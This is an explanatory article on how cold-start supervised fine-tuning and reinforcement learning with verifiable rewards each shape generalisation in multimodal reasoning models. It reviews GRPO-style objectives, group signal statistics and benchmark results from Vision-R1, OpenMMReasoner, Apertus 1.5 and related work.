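# Cold-start fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in multimodal models: what each stage contributes to generalisation

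## What the two stages do and what it means to generalise

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to read charts, solve geometry problems from a diagram, interpret medical scans and, with additional components, steer robots. Many models that write out their reasoning before answering learned to do so in two stages. In the first, which developers call the cold start, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts questions, a program compares each answer with the known result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about how much each stage helps the skill carry over to tasks, images and subjects outside the training data, and some developers skip the cold start.

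*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on these models, describes three parts that modern designs share. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a visual token. A language model reads and writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A connector lets the language model use the visual tokens alongside the words. In Qwen3-VL, a widely used family of downloadable models, the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

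Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforced MLLM*, a survey of reinforcement learning for multimodal models, that work so far has concentrated on text-only reasoning traces (the written steps before the final answer), even when the question includes a picture. A wrong answer can therefore come from a misread diagram or from bad algebra, and checking only the final answer does not show which.

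### Where the recipe came from

The recipe started with text models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, both built on the large language model DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained one of them, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning it first. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own steps. However, its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

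The other model, R1, began with a cold start, which was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few thousand reasoning traces. SFT trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token. Reinforcement learning followed, then a second round of SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek calls the motive for the cold start "primarily product-driven", because users liked traces that read like a person thinking. The model didn't need a cold start to begin learning, since R1-Zero had already learned without one. R1-Zero also wrote the raw traces for R1's cold start, which another model then tidied and people checked.

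After the cold start alone, the intermediate model scored 71.7 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6 for R1-Zero. On AIME it scored 59.0 against R1-Zero's 77.9, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as a partial loss of reasoning ability. That comparison is uneven, because R1-Zero had completed all of its reinforcement learning before the intermediate model had started any. The intermediate model's AIME score was also far above the 15.6% at which R1-Zero began, so imitation greatly improved mathematics too. The next round of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score to 74.0, and the finished R1 reached 79.8.

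R1-Zero's reasoning may not have come from rewards alone. DeepSeek's base model had read a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek credits exposure to reasoning text for the base model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions at all. A small vision-language model may lack this advantage.

Multimodal researchers copied both versions within months. Zhou and Qiu's survey lists early applications to object recognition, image segmentation and video. By November 2025 the longer pipeline was routine enough that the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes it in one sentence, as SFT on long reasoning traces, then distillation from stronger teacher models, then reinforcement learning.

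### Imitating worked solutions

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the two stages on Qwen vision-language models with training data from a common source. Their SFT loss, spelled out token by token, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^{(n)}|}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(n)}_t \mid x^{(n)},\, y^{(n)}_{<t}\big)$$

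Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $x^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th input (image and question), and $y^{(n)}$ is the worked solution to imitate, with $|y^{(n)}|$ tokens. The model's adjustable weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token, given the input and the solution's earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so most of the sum comes from tokens the model rates as unlikely.

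Developers choose which tokens count towards the loss. In *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), where the model uses visual tools, the loss covers the model's actions, each conditioned on what has happened so far. *EmbodyAgent* (2026), which studies agents that write programs to act in an environment, excludes the prompt, the images and the feedback from tools. *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on dialogues that open with a deliberate mistake, which the model then has to correct. It masks the mistake from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to make it.

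The formula does not measure whether the answer is correct. It gives a stock phrase as much weight as the digit that decides the answer, and it trains the model to follow the teacher's solution even when the model would have reached the right result another way.

### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the worked solution with a score. For an input $x$ and a rollout $o$ (one complete answer sampled from the model), Yu and He's team use

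$$r(x,o)=\lambda\, r_{\text{acc}}(a,o)+(1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{format}}(o)$$

The accuracy term $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The format term $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required layout, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9, so the accuracy term dominates. DeepSeek weighted the two terms equally. Some recipes, including the text-only *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), drop the format term on the grounds that it can hinder exploration.

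Next the score has to become an update to the weights. The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, needed a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer was likely to do. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Training maximises

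$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+J_2+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Reading from the left:

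- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled groups, and $G$ is the number of rollouts per question.
- $J_i$ is what the $i$-th rollout contributes: an average over its tokens, which $t$ counts. $|o_i|$ is the rollout's length in tokens.
- $A_i$ is the advantage: the rollout's reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\mu$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage.
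- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current model gives to token $o_{i,t}$, divided by the probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the slightly older copy that wrote the rollout.
- The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a good answer stops earning credit once its probability has grown by a fifth.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

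*DAPO* (2025), a popular variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises only the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. It also replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong with newly sampled ones. It averages the loss over tokens instead of answers, adds a penalty that grows with length for overlong answers, and drops the KL term.

*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of SFT and GRPO in the same form, in which each token's log-probability is raised in proportion to a coefficient. The methods differ in where the text comes from and what the coefficient is. SFT uses text from a fixed dataset, and its coefficient is always 1. GRPO uses text that the model being trained has just generated, and its coefficient, which can be negative, is the advantage plus a correction for the KL term. Researchers call text sampled from the model in training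 on-policy and text from anywhere else off-policy.

### When a group carries no signal

Suppose a model samples eight rollouts for one question, and each gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the two correct rollouts more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely.

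If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are right. The question has used up eight rollouts and taught the model nothing about itself. (The weights may still move a little. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the KL term has a gradient of its own, which does not vanish with the advantage.)

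If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$. The remaining share of groups, $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$, contains both successes and failures to compare. This formula follows from a proof by Aphale and Liu (2026) in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*.

| Chance of success per rollout | Groups with signal, 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
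|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

This is the main argument for a cold start. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries gets no signal from more than nine groups in ten. If imitation raises its success rate to one in five, most groups become useful, a larger gain than it would get from eight times as many rollouts at the old rate. Yu and He's team use this to explain their finding that SFT before reinforcement learning helped weak models more than strong ones. The explanation is also consistent with R1-Zero, which had no cold start. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, and at a success rate of 15.6%, about 93% of such groups carry signal.

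If a model's success rate is exactly zero, more rollouts do not help reinforcement learning. Before any fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter model in *EmbodyAgent* failed to follow the required interaction format in all 100 of its held-out test situations, which is a very clear case for a cold start.

The probability $p$ belongs to a single question, though, so an average over questions can mislead badly. A model that always solves one question in five and never solves the rest has an average of 20% but gets no signal from any question. In real training runs, some questions give a signal and others don't. In *VL-Rethinker* (2025), the share of questions with non-zero advantages fell from about 40% to below 20% while a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model was being trained. In *Skywork R1V2* (2025), it fell from about 60% to under 40%. Part of such a decline comes from the model's success,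 since in *DAPO* the number of questions that the model always gets right keeps growing during training. DAPO's filter remedies this part of the decline, which a cold start does not. Adding the filter raised the AIME score of a text-only model from 42 to 50, the largest single gain among the paper's changes.

The training signal can also reward the wrong thing. A model that guesses blindly on four-option multiple choice is right 25% of the time, so 90% of its groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, and the difference between them is luck. The format term can also reward wrong answers for their layout. Suppose all eight answers are wrong but two have the right layout. With $\lambda=0.9$, those two get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small gap, giving the two answers an advantage of +1.73. Correct answers got the same advantage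 in the earlier example, so training reinforces layout here as strongly as it reinforced correctness there.

A cold start that goes on too long can also destroy the learning signal. Aphale and Liu trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the same SFT data before GRPO. More SFT raised the success rate before reinforcement learning from 15.1% to 18.7%. But during reinforcement learning, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would solve a problem peaked at 0.806 after the shortest SFT and at 0.481 after the longest. The heavily tuned model produced near-identical answers, and its success rate fell to 2% during GRPO. At that rate, 85% of groups contain no correct answer. A larger coding model with a success rate above 35% showed no such damage.

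One of their side experiments suggests that empty groups are not the whole explanation. They retrained the worst checkpoint with label smoothing, which spreads some probability over all tokens. The retrained checkpoint started reinforcement learning with a 60% success rate, high enough that nearly every group should carry signal, but it still did worse than any other run, peaking at 0.214. This was only one run, but it shows that having signal at the start does not guarantee that GRPO works, even though it looks necessary.

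### Other reasons for each stage

Developers give two more reasons for a cold start: the checking program has to find the answer before it can score it, and some rewards need more structure than that. *StructReward* (2026) scores individual reasoning steps, so its 5,000 cold-start examples all have numbered steps with a boxed result in each. This layout lets the program line up and compare steps, but the paper states that it is not evidence of good reasoning.

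The other reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the rollouts, so it can't reinforce zooming into an image or revising a first answer if the model never does either. *VepAgent* (2026), which uses tools to predict events in video, first tried reinforcement learning without SFT and found that the model called its tools less and less as training went on. Its developers then added SFT before reinforcement learning. They suspect, based only on preliminary experiments, that the images the tools returned looked too unlike the model's earlier training data. The decline itself is easy to believe, because using a tool badly lowers the reward, and training then discourages the model from using it.

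In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. This requires only questions with known answers, which are far easier to obtain than worked solutions. Training rewards any route to the right answer, including routes that no teacher would take. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it hypothesised that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. The model also learns from wrong attempts, because training makes their tokens less likely, whereas the SFT loss contains no wrong answers to learn from. According to several theories, practising on its own text also makes the model's new skill carry over better, or at least keeps old skills intact.

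However, the training reward can rise without better generalisation. In Yu and He's GRPO runs, accuracy on held-out mathematics benchmarks rose, flattened and then fell while the training reward kept climbing. A cold start reduced this overfitting in their experiments.

### Six meanings of generalisation

The best-known conclusion about the two stages, from Chu and colleagues in 2025, is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises and reinforcement learning (RL) generalises. Zhou and Qiu's survey reports much the same of early multimodal work, where RL matched SFT on tests like the training data and beat it on out-of-distribution tests, whose items differ from the training data in some stated way. There are at least six kinds of out-of-distribution test, depending on what that difference is.

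| Kind | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed rule | The instructions | A card game where the jack counts as 10 in training and as 11 in the test |
| Changed appearance | The look of the input | The same game with red cards after training on black ones |
| New benchmark, same subject | The source and style of the questions | Geometry problems from another collection |
| New subject | The knowledge and the type of problem | Medical scans after training on mathematics |
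| Another modality | The kind of input | Text-only problems after training on images |
| Retention | Nothing new; the test covers skills from before | Describing photographs as well as before the mathematics training |

Each kind of generalisation can fail for a different reason. A model that has stopped using the instructions can fail when the rule changes. When the colours change, a model can fail because it has tied its answers to surface features or because its encoder misreads the new picture. Text-only tests bypass the encoder, so a gain on them isn't evidence of better visual perception. Retention depends on what fine-tuning overwrote, and a model can master a new task while losing an old one.

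When Yu and He's team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in several ways, the ranking of the resulting versions depended on the type of benchmark. Reinforcement learning with DAPO and no cold start gave the best average on four visual mathematics benchmarks, with 56.0 against 53.6 for SFT alone and 48.9 for the original model. On five general visual benchmarks, the same DAPO model came last with 65.8, behind SFT alone with 67.4, and the original model beat every trained version with 69.3. On text-only tests, SFT scored slightly higher than GRPO without a cold start. The gaps are a few points and the models all come from one family, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

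The average over general benchmarks hides differences between them. SFT scored higher than GRPO on MMVet-Hard, which has open-ended questions (55.6 against 48.9), but lower on RealWorldQA, which has structured ones (64.4 against 70.1). Some of the apparent transfer between subjects may just reflect how well a model handles a certain answer format.

Whether a test is out-of-domain also depends on which training data it is compared with. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO on questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks and labelled all its other benchmarks out-of-domain. Scores on two Chinese ones rose from 73.2 to 79.6 and from 84.6 to 88.8. These are still mathematics tests, so the result belongs in the third row of the table. The researchers deliberately withheld the other SFT questions from the reinforcement learning stage, so the tests are out-of-domain for that stage but not necessarily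 for the model. In any two-stage recipe, the cold start may already have covered what the second stage appears to generalise to.

Within one project, a cold start can seem unhelpful on one test and critical on another. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a text-only study of operations research problems, found that GRPO straight from the base model did slightly better on questions like the training data, with a final 48.0% against 46.6% after SFT. The cold start was critical on a harder held-out set, but that test measured the range covered by several samples instead of one answer per question.

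Cold starts most often look bad on retention. *VisionThink* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 or 8,000 examples that GPT-4o had helped to write, and both versions were weaker than the original. Reinforcement learning improved them, but they remained weaker than models that had skipped the cold start. The developers blame their narrow SFT data. Models in *iVGR* (2026) also had mixed results after a cold start, possibly because of forgetting, but after reinforcement learning they beat both the cold-start versions and the originals on average. Yu and He's team found that traces from Qwen models did little harm to a Qwen model's old skills, while traces from a mixture of other sources did more. A drop in retention after SFT may therefore be due to the choice of teacher as much as to SFT itself.

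## How developers build the two stages and what scores they report

A cold start needs worked solutions to questions about images, and good ones were scarce in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 wrote good reasoning traces but accepted only text, so *Vision-R1* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used another model to describe each image in words.

### From an image to a reasoning trace

The team first gives Qwen2.5-VL-72B an image, a question and the known answer, and the model writes a rough description and solution. The team then gives the same model the image, the question and this rough solution, and asks for a description that includes every detail the answer depends on. DeepSeek-R1 answers the question from this description, without the image. If its final answer differs from the known one, the team discards its reasoning trace. The team then uses rules to remove traces with inconsistent logic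 and to replace some words so that the text reads coherently. Finally, the team pairs each remaining trace with the original image, so the model in training learns to produce from an image the text that R1 wrote from a description.

A bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati shows why the team added the rough solution. A plain caption named the axes and years but left out the values, and R1 guessed 34.2. A caption that drew on the rough solution listed the values, and R1 gave the correct answer, 40.1.

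The captioning model already has the answer when it writes the rough solution, so its caption can reveal the answer. A matching final answer therefore doesn't prove that the model read the picture correctly. The traces also can't show a model re-examining the image, because R1 never received it.

The finished dataset has 200,000 examples, built from two source collections of about 100,000 and 260,000. The word "Wait" appears 585,719 times in the dataset, nearly three times per example, compared with 1,122 times in the larger source collection. Huang's team wanted this kind of self-interruption, which earlier multimodal datasets lacked.

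A trace with a correct final answer may still be a poor one to imitate. In *HaPRL* (2026), a project on models that search an image by cropping it, the developers started with 7,267 traces. They dropped those with more than six turns, then those full of recovery phrases or repeated sentences, which left 6,057. These habits survive SFT and turn into endless loops during reinforcement learning. The developers also found that checkpoints with a lower SFT loss often looped more, so they chose the starting point for reinforcement learning by sampling answers to 20 held-out prompts and checking how many finished, pointed to a valid region and stayed within the length limit. *EmbodyAgent* reports a similar check of layout and tool calls after ten passes over its SFT data.

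### Vision-R1 and the length of reasoning

Huang's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 200,000 examples for two passes. This lowered its average score on three visual mathematics benchmarks (MathVista, MathVerse and MM-Math) from 49.6 to 44.5. The fine-tuned model had learned to question itself as R1 does, but not to answer as accurately. Its answers averaged 3,566 tokens, compared with 1,285 for a version trained only with reinforcement learning, and its correct answers tended to be short.

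GRPO on about 10,000 mathematics questions didn't repair this by itself. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, the model scored 47.7 after 300 steps, still below the original. The team then tried a limit of 4,000 tokens for the first 100 steps and 8,000 for another 100. They gave a reward of 1 to a correct answer in the right layout and 0 to everything else, rather than adding separate rewards for layout and correctness. An answer that the limit cut off before its conclusion therefore received 0. The final model scored 55.4, with answers averaging 2,057 tokens.

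The number of rollouts per question also changed with the limit, from 4 at 16,000 tokens to 16 at 4,000, which kept sampling compute about equal. The larger groups don't explain the improvement, since 16 rollouts at the long limit scored only 47.9. Keeping the 4,000-token limit throughout gave 54.3, so most of the benefit came from the early restriction. For these comparisons, the team tested the model every five steps over the last 50 and reported the best checkpoint, so a difference of about one point means little.

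Huang's team also ran reinforcement learning with the same length limits but no cold start, which allows a direct comparison:

| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with length limits |
|---|---|---|
| No cold start | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| Cold start | 44.5 | 55.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 2.2 points without a cold start and 10.9 with one. The cold start alone lowered the score by 5.1 points, but when reinforcement learning followed, the final score was 3.6 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone. Each stage's contribution therefore depends on the other, so comparing scores before and after a stage doesn't give a fixed value for it.

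The traces seem to matter more than the extra questions. When the team ran SFT on the same questions with answers but no traces, and then applied reinforcement learning, the score fell to 39.8, which is 12 points lower than without SFT.

The immediate effect of a cold start also depends on the model. With the same SFT data and settings, Llama-3.2-11B-V's average on the three benchmarks rose from 20.4 to 38.6, and its scores on four general visual benchmarks also rose. Llama started far lower than Qwen, which fits the finding by Yu and He's team that SFT helps weak models more. But the two models come from different families, so their starting scores aren't the only difference.

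### OpenMMReasoner's cold start

By November 2025 developers could skip the captions, because good vision-language teachers were available. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and model for *OpenMMReasoner*, along with tests of many separate design choices. They began with about 103,000 questions and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the SFT tests they used the average score on MathVision, MathVerse and MathVista, which was 45.3 for the original model.

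The choice between two teachers made little difference. The model scored 49.8 with traces from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 50.5 with traces from the newer, larger Qwen3-VL-235B. In both cases the team kept only traces whose answers passed a rule-based check and a check by another language model, about 59,000 in all.

Collecting more traces for the same questions helped much more. Two traces per question gave 52.7, four gave 52.9 and eight gave 55.2. Zhang's team credits the variety of the solutions. But eight traces per question also mean far more training text, and the team didn't compare them with the same number of traces for new questions, so the gain could have come from either the variety or the amount of text.

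Removing very short traces from those that had passed the answer checks lowered the average score from 55.2 to 54.2, and filtering by difficulty lowered it to 51.3. The team kept all the checked traces, about 583,000 examples. Adding mathematics from two other datasets, one with images and one with text only, raised the average to 56.3 and brought the cold-start dataset to 874,000 examples.

### OpenMMReasoner's reinforcement learning

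The second stage used about 74,000 questions on science, mathematics, charts and puzzles. The reward gave accuracy a weight of 0.9 and format 0.1, as in Yu and He's experiments. The team replaced GRPO with group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token and clips it more tightly. Training ran for 1,232 steps, until the reward levelled off.

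| Benchmark | Original model | After cold start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 69.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| MathVerse | 41.1 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| WeMath | 53.1 | 67.2 | 79.0 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 51.8 | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| LogicVista | 47.9 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv, reasoning about charts | 36.4 | 39.7 | 46.1 |
| CharXiv, describing charts | 67.3 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| Average of all 12 visual scores | 42.7 | 49.4 | 54.3 |
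| AIME 2024 (text only) | 6.7 | 16.7 | 27.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (text only) | 31.8 | 35.4 | 38.9 |

On average, the cold start added 6.7 points and reinforcement learning added another 4.9. However, the LogicVista score fell slightly after the cold start, and chart description lost a little of its gain during reinforcement learning. WeMath improved most, but some of the training questions came from We-Math 2.0, a related dataset, so its gain is weaker evidence of improvement on unfamiliar problems.

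The text-only scores rose during reinforcement learning, even though Zhang's team says it used only multimodal data in this stage. The team takes this as evidence of cross-modal transfer. But the cold start had included text-only mathematics, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a text skill the model already had. A cold start without text-only problems would be a cleaner test.

The gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on the algorithm. Starting from the same cold-start model, which scored 49.4, and using 16 rollouts per question, GSPO reached 54.3, GRPO 51.1 and DAPO 48.9. A team that had tried only DAPO might have concluded that reinforcement learning adds nothing after a good cold start. Halving the rollouts lowered GSPO's score by 2.7 points, and raising the format weight from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered GRPO's by 4.1.

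The team also ran the second stage from a cold start without the added mathematics:

| Cold start | Before reinforcement learning | After DAPO | After GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without added mathematics | 49.2 | 49.6 | 51.0 |
| With added mathematics | 49.4 | 48.9 | 54.3 |

The two cold starts scored equally well before reinforcement learning. After GSPO, one led by 3.3 points, and after DAPO, the other led by a small margin. These appear to be single runs, but they suggest that an SFT score poorly predicts how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. *HaPRL* reports a similar finding for the SFT loss.

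All of these runs began with a cold start. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed that the recipe works with nearly 950,000 examples and that reinforcement learning can improve on their cold start. They didn't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without it, so their results would leave that cell empty in a table like the earlier one for Vision-R1.

Filling that cell fairly would also require giving both models equal training, which Vision-R1 did not do. Its two-stage model was trained on 200,000 traces from a much larger model before reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions. The version without a cold start was trained only on the 10,000. A fairer baseline would also use the cold-start questions for reinforcement learning, or train for as long as both stages combined.

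### Apertus 1.5, with and without traces

A cleaner experiment on the supervised stage came from Apertus, a family of fully open models led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5, which adds images and audio to what had been a text model. Qwen's models use a visual encoder alongside the language model. Apertus 1.5 instead uses a separate tokeniser to convert each image beforehand into codes from a fixed list of 131,072, which the language model processes in the same way as words.

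The team made two versions of each eligible training conversation, one with a reasoning trace and one without, and kept the prompt, images and visible answer the same. It then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on text alone or on text plus multimodal data, each with and without traces. The multimodal runs used three random seeds, and the text-only runs used one. In testing, the team either forced the model to write a trace before answering (thinking on) or prevented it from writing one (thinking off).

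| What changed in training | Thinking in the test | Text, 16 benchmarks | Vision, 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added multimodal data, no traces | Off | 0.0 | – |
| Added multimodal data, with traces | Off | +0.9 | – |
| Added multimodal data, with traces | On | +3.1 | – |
| Added traces to the multimodal mixture | On, compared with off for the model without traces | +0.2 | +3.8 |
| Added traces to the multimodal mixture | Off | 0.0 | −2.2 |

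In this case, a supervised stage with many images caused no average loss on text. The traces raised vision scores when the model wrote out its reasoning, but lowered them for all three seeds when thinking was off. This suggests that the traces did not teach the model to read images more accurately, because some of the gain should then have remained with thinking off.

Effects on individual benchmarks were much larger than the averages. With thinking on, traces added 7 to 18 points on mathematics but lowered scores on two tests of following instructions, IFEval by 14 points and Multi-IF by 12. The team attributes most of that loss to traces that became repetitive and never finished, which happened about a quarter of the time. Among the vision benchmarks, MMStar rose by 18.2 points and MMMU by 7.3, while three tests that depend on reading text in images fell by between 2.5 and 4.0. MathVision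 also fell by 4.1, which is evidence against a general claim that traces help with visual mathematics.

A change in answer style can easily be mistaken for a change in ability. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, adding multimodal data without traces lowered the score by 35.5 points. The model had mostly started to reply with just a number. Its median reply was four words long, compared with 137 for the text-only model. Xu's team left this benchmark out of the averages.

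The two multimodal models trained on equal numbers of conversations, but the one with traces trained on 27.5 billion tokens and the one without on 19.6 billion. Part of any gain could therefore come from the longer training.

### Traces from stronger models and later reinforcement learning

Xu's team also asked how traces from stronger models affect the reinforcement learning that follows. Some earlier studies had found that such traces limit exploration, while others had found that they give the model a better start.

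The team trained two models, one that had learned from text traces and one that had learned from both text and multimodal traces, for 200 steps of GRPO on text-only questions. Each model had separate runs for mathematics, reasoning puzzles and instruction following. On mathematics, the model with multimodal traces started ahead and gained more. On reasoning puzzles, both models gained equally, so the model with multimodal traces kept its lead. On instruction following, where the SFT data contained few traces, the two models' scores converged.

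So text-only reinforcement learning didn't erase the advantage of the multimodal SFT. But every model that went through reinforcement learning had first learned from traces, so the comparison can't show whether traces from a stronger model help or hinder the second stage. The multimodal model had also trained on 2.7 times as many tokens, each curve comes from a single run, and the tests contained no images.

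### How the 2026 models divide the work

In large models, SFT can refer to very different kinds of training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a family that learns to use images during pre-training. Its Flash model trains on 26 trillion tokens of text and then 22 trillion tokens of mixed text, images, video and audio before any fine-tuning. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA attached visual and audio encoders to a finished language model and used SFT to train the combined model to process visual and audio input. This SFT took seven stages and about 467 billion tokens, most of them for tasks such as reading documents, describing images and transcribing speech. Only some of the data consisted of reasoning traces, which came partly from Qwen and Kimi models. DeepSeek's cold start of a few thousand traces had a much narrower purpose, so a claim that "SFT" helps or harms generalisation in one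 project may not hold in another.

NVIDIA then began the second stage with a round of preference training, followed by reinforcement learning on text, then images, then all inputs together, then text again. Before the mixed round, it tested how often the model already solved each question, and for most types of question it kept those with success rates between 10% and 90%. With 16 rollouts per question, even a question at either end of that range gives both right and wrong answers about 81% of the time.

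NVIDIA also gave partial credit for imperfect layout, because models often make small format errors after SFT and a correct answer would otherwise earn nothing. Vision-R1's reward gave no credit for imperfect layout. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) takes a middle course. After a single pass of SFT, its developers ran 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning and cut the format weight to 0.1 after the first 500, once the layout had become stable.

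The finished Nemotron model scored 82.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 89.1 for the text model it was built from. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, it scored higher than the text model, 74.2 to 71.5. Comparing only the first and last models can reveal a loss like the one on AIME, but not which of the dozen stages caused it.

Xu and colleagues published text scores for Apertus 1.5 after each stage. Reinforcement learning used about 349,000 questions, 50,000 of which included images. The 8-billion-parameter model then went through two more stages. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained it to favour the better of two answers, as chosen by a judge model. The last, which the 70-billion-parameter model skipped, trained it to follow a published charter of values.

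| Model and test set, thinking off | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | After DPO | After charter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, development benchmarks | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| 8B, held-out benchmarks | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| 70B, development benchmarks | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 | – |
| 70B, held-out benchmarks | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 | – |

The team used the development benchmarks to guide its choices and never consulted the held-out ones when selecting checkpoints. Reinforcement learning brought similar gains on both sets. DPO's gains were smaller on the held-out set, at 0.7 points for the larger model compared with 5.9 on the development set. That may not be a failure to generalise, because DPO greatly improved scores in chat, safety and tool use, which only the development set tests.

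In one side experiment, Xu's team skipped reinforcement learning and applied DPO to the 8-billion-parameter model straight after SFT. Training on pairs of the model's own answers raised its IFEval score from 80.2 to 86.1, about the same as the 85.8 it reached with reinforcement learning and program-checked rewards. Training on pairs written by other models left the score at 80.0. The two DPO versions also used different judges, so the source of the answers wasn't the only difference between them. Still, the result suggests that on this test, training on the model's own answers mattered more than whether a program or another model scored them.

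## Tests that change the rules or the appearance of a task

A developer who trains on a million examples can rarely be sure that the test questions are new to the model. With a small artificial task, researchers can generate every training example themselves, change one thing and test again. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this with a card game and a street navigation task in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. All of their successful RL runs began with SFT, although the title doesn't mention this.

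### The card game and the navigation task

Chu's team used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards, as text or as a picture, and has to write an equation that equals 24 and uses each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the changed-rule test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these face cards. The prompt states the rule in both cases.

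With an ace, two 2s and a jack, a model can make 24 as (10 + 2) × 2 × 1 if the jack counts as 10. If the jack counts as 11, the same equation gives 26, and the model needs a different one, such as (11 + 2 − 1) × 2. A model that applies the stated rule and can do the arithmetic can find the new equation, but one that has learned to count a jack as 10 will keep giving the old answer.

The changed-look test keeps the rule. The model trains on spades and clubs, then plays with hearts and diamonds.

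The navigation task, V-IRL, uses real street views. The model follows written directions that mention landmarks, and at each point it chooses whether to turn, go forward or stop. It trains on 1,000 routes in New York, where it expresses turns as compass directions ("northeast"). The test that changes the rules requires relative directions instead ("slightly left"). The test that changes the appearance uses 18 routes in nine cities, including two New York routes that are not in the training data.

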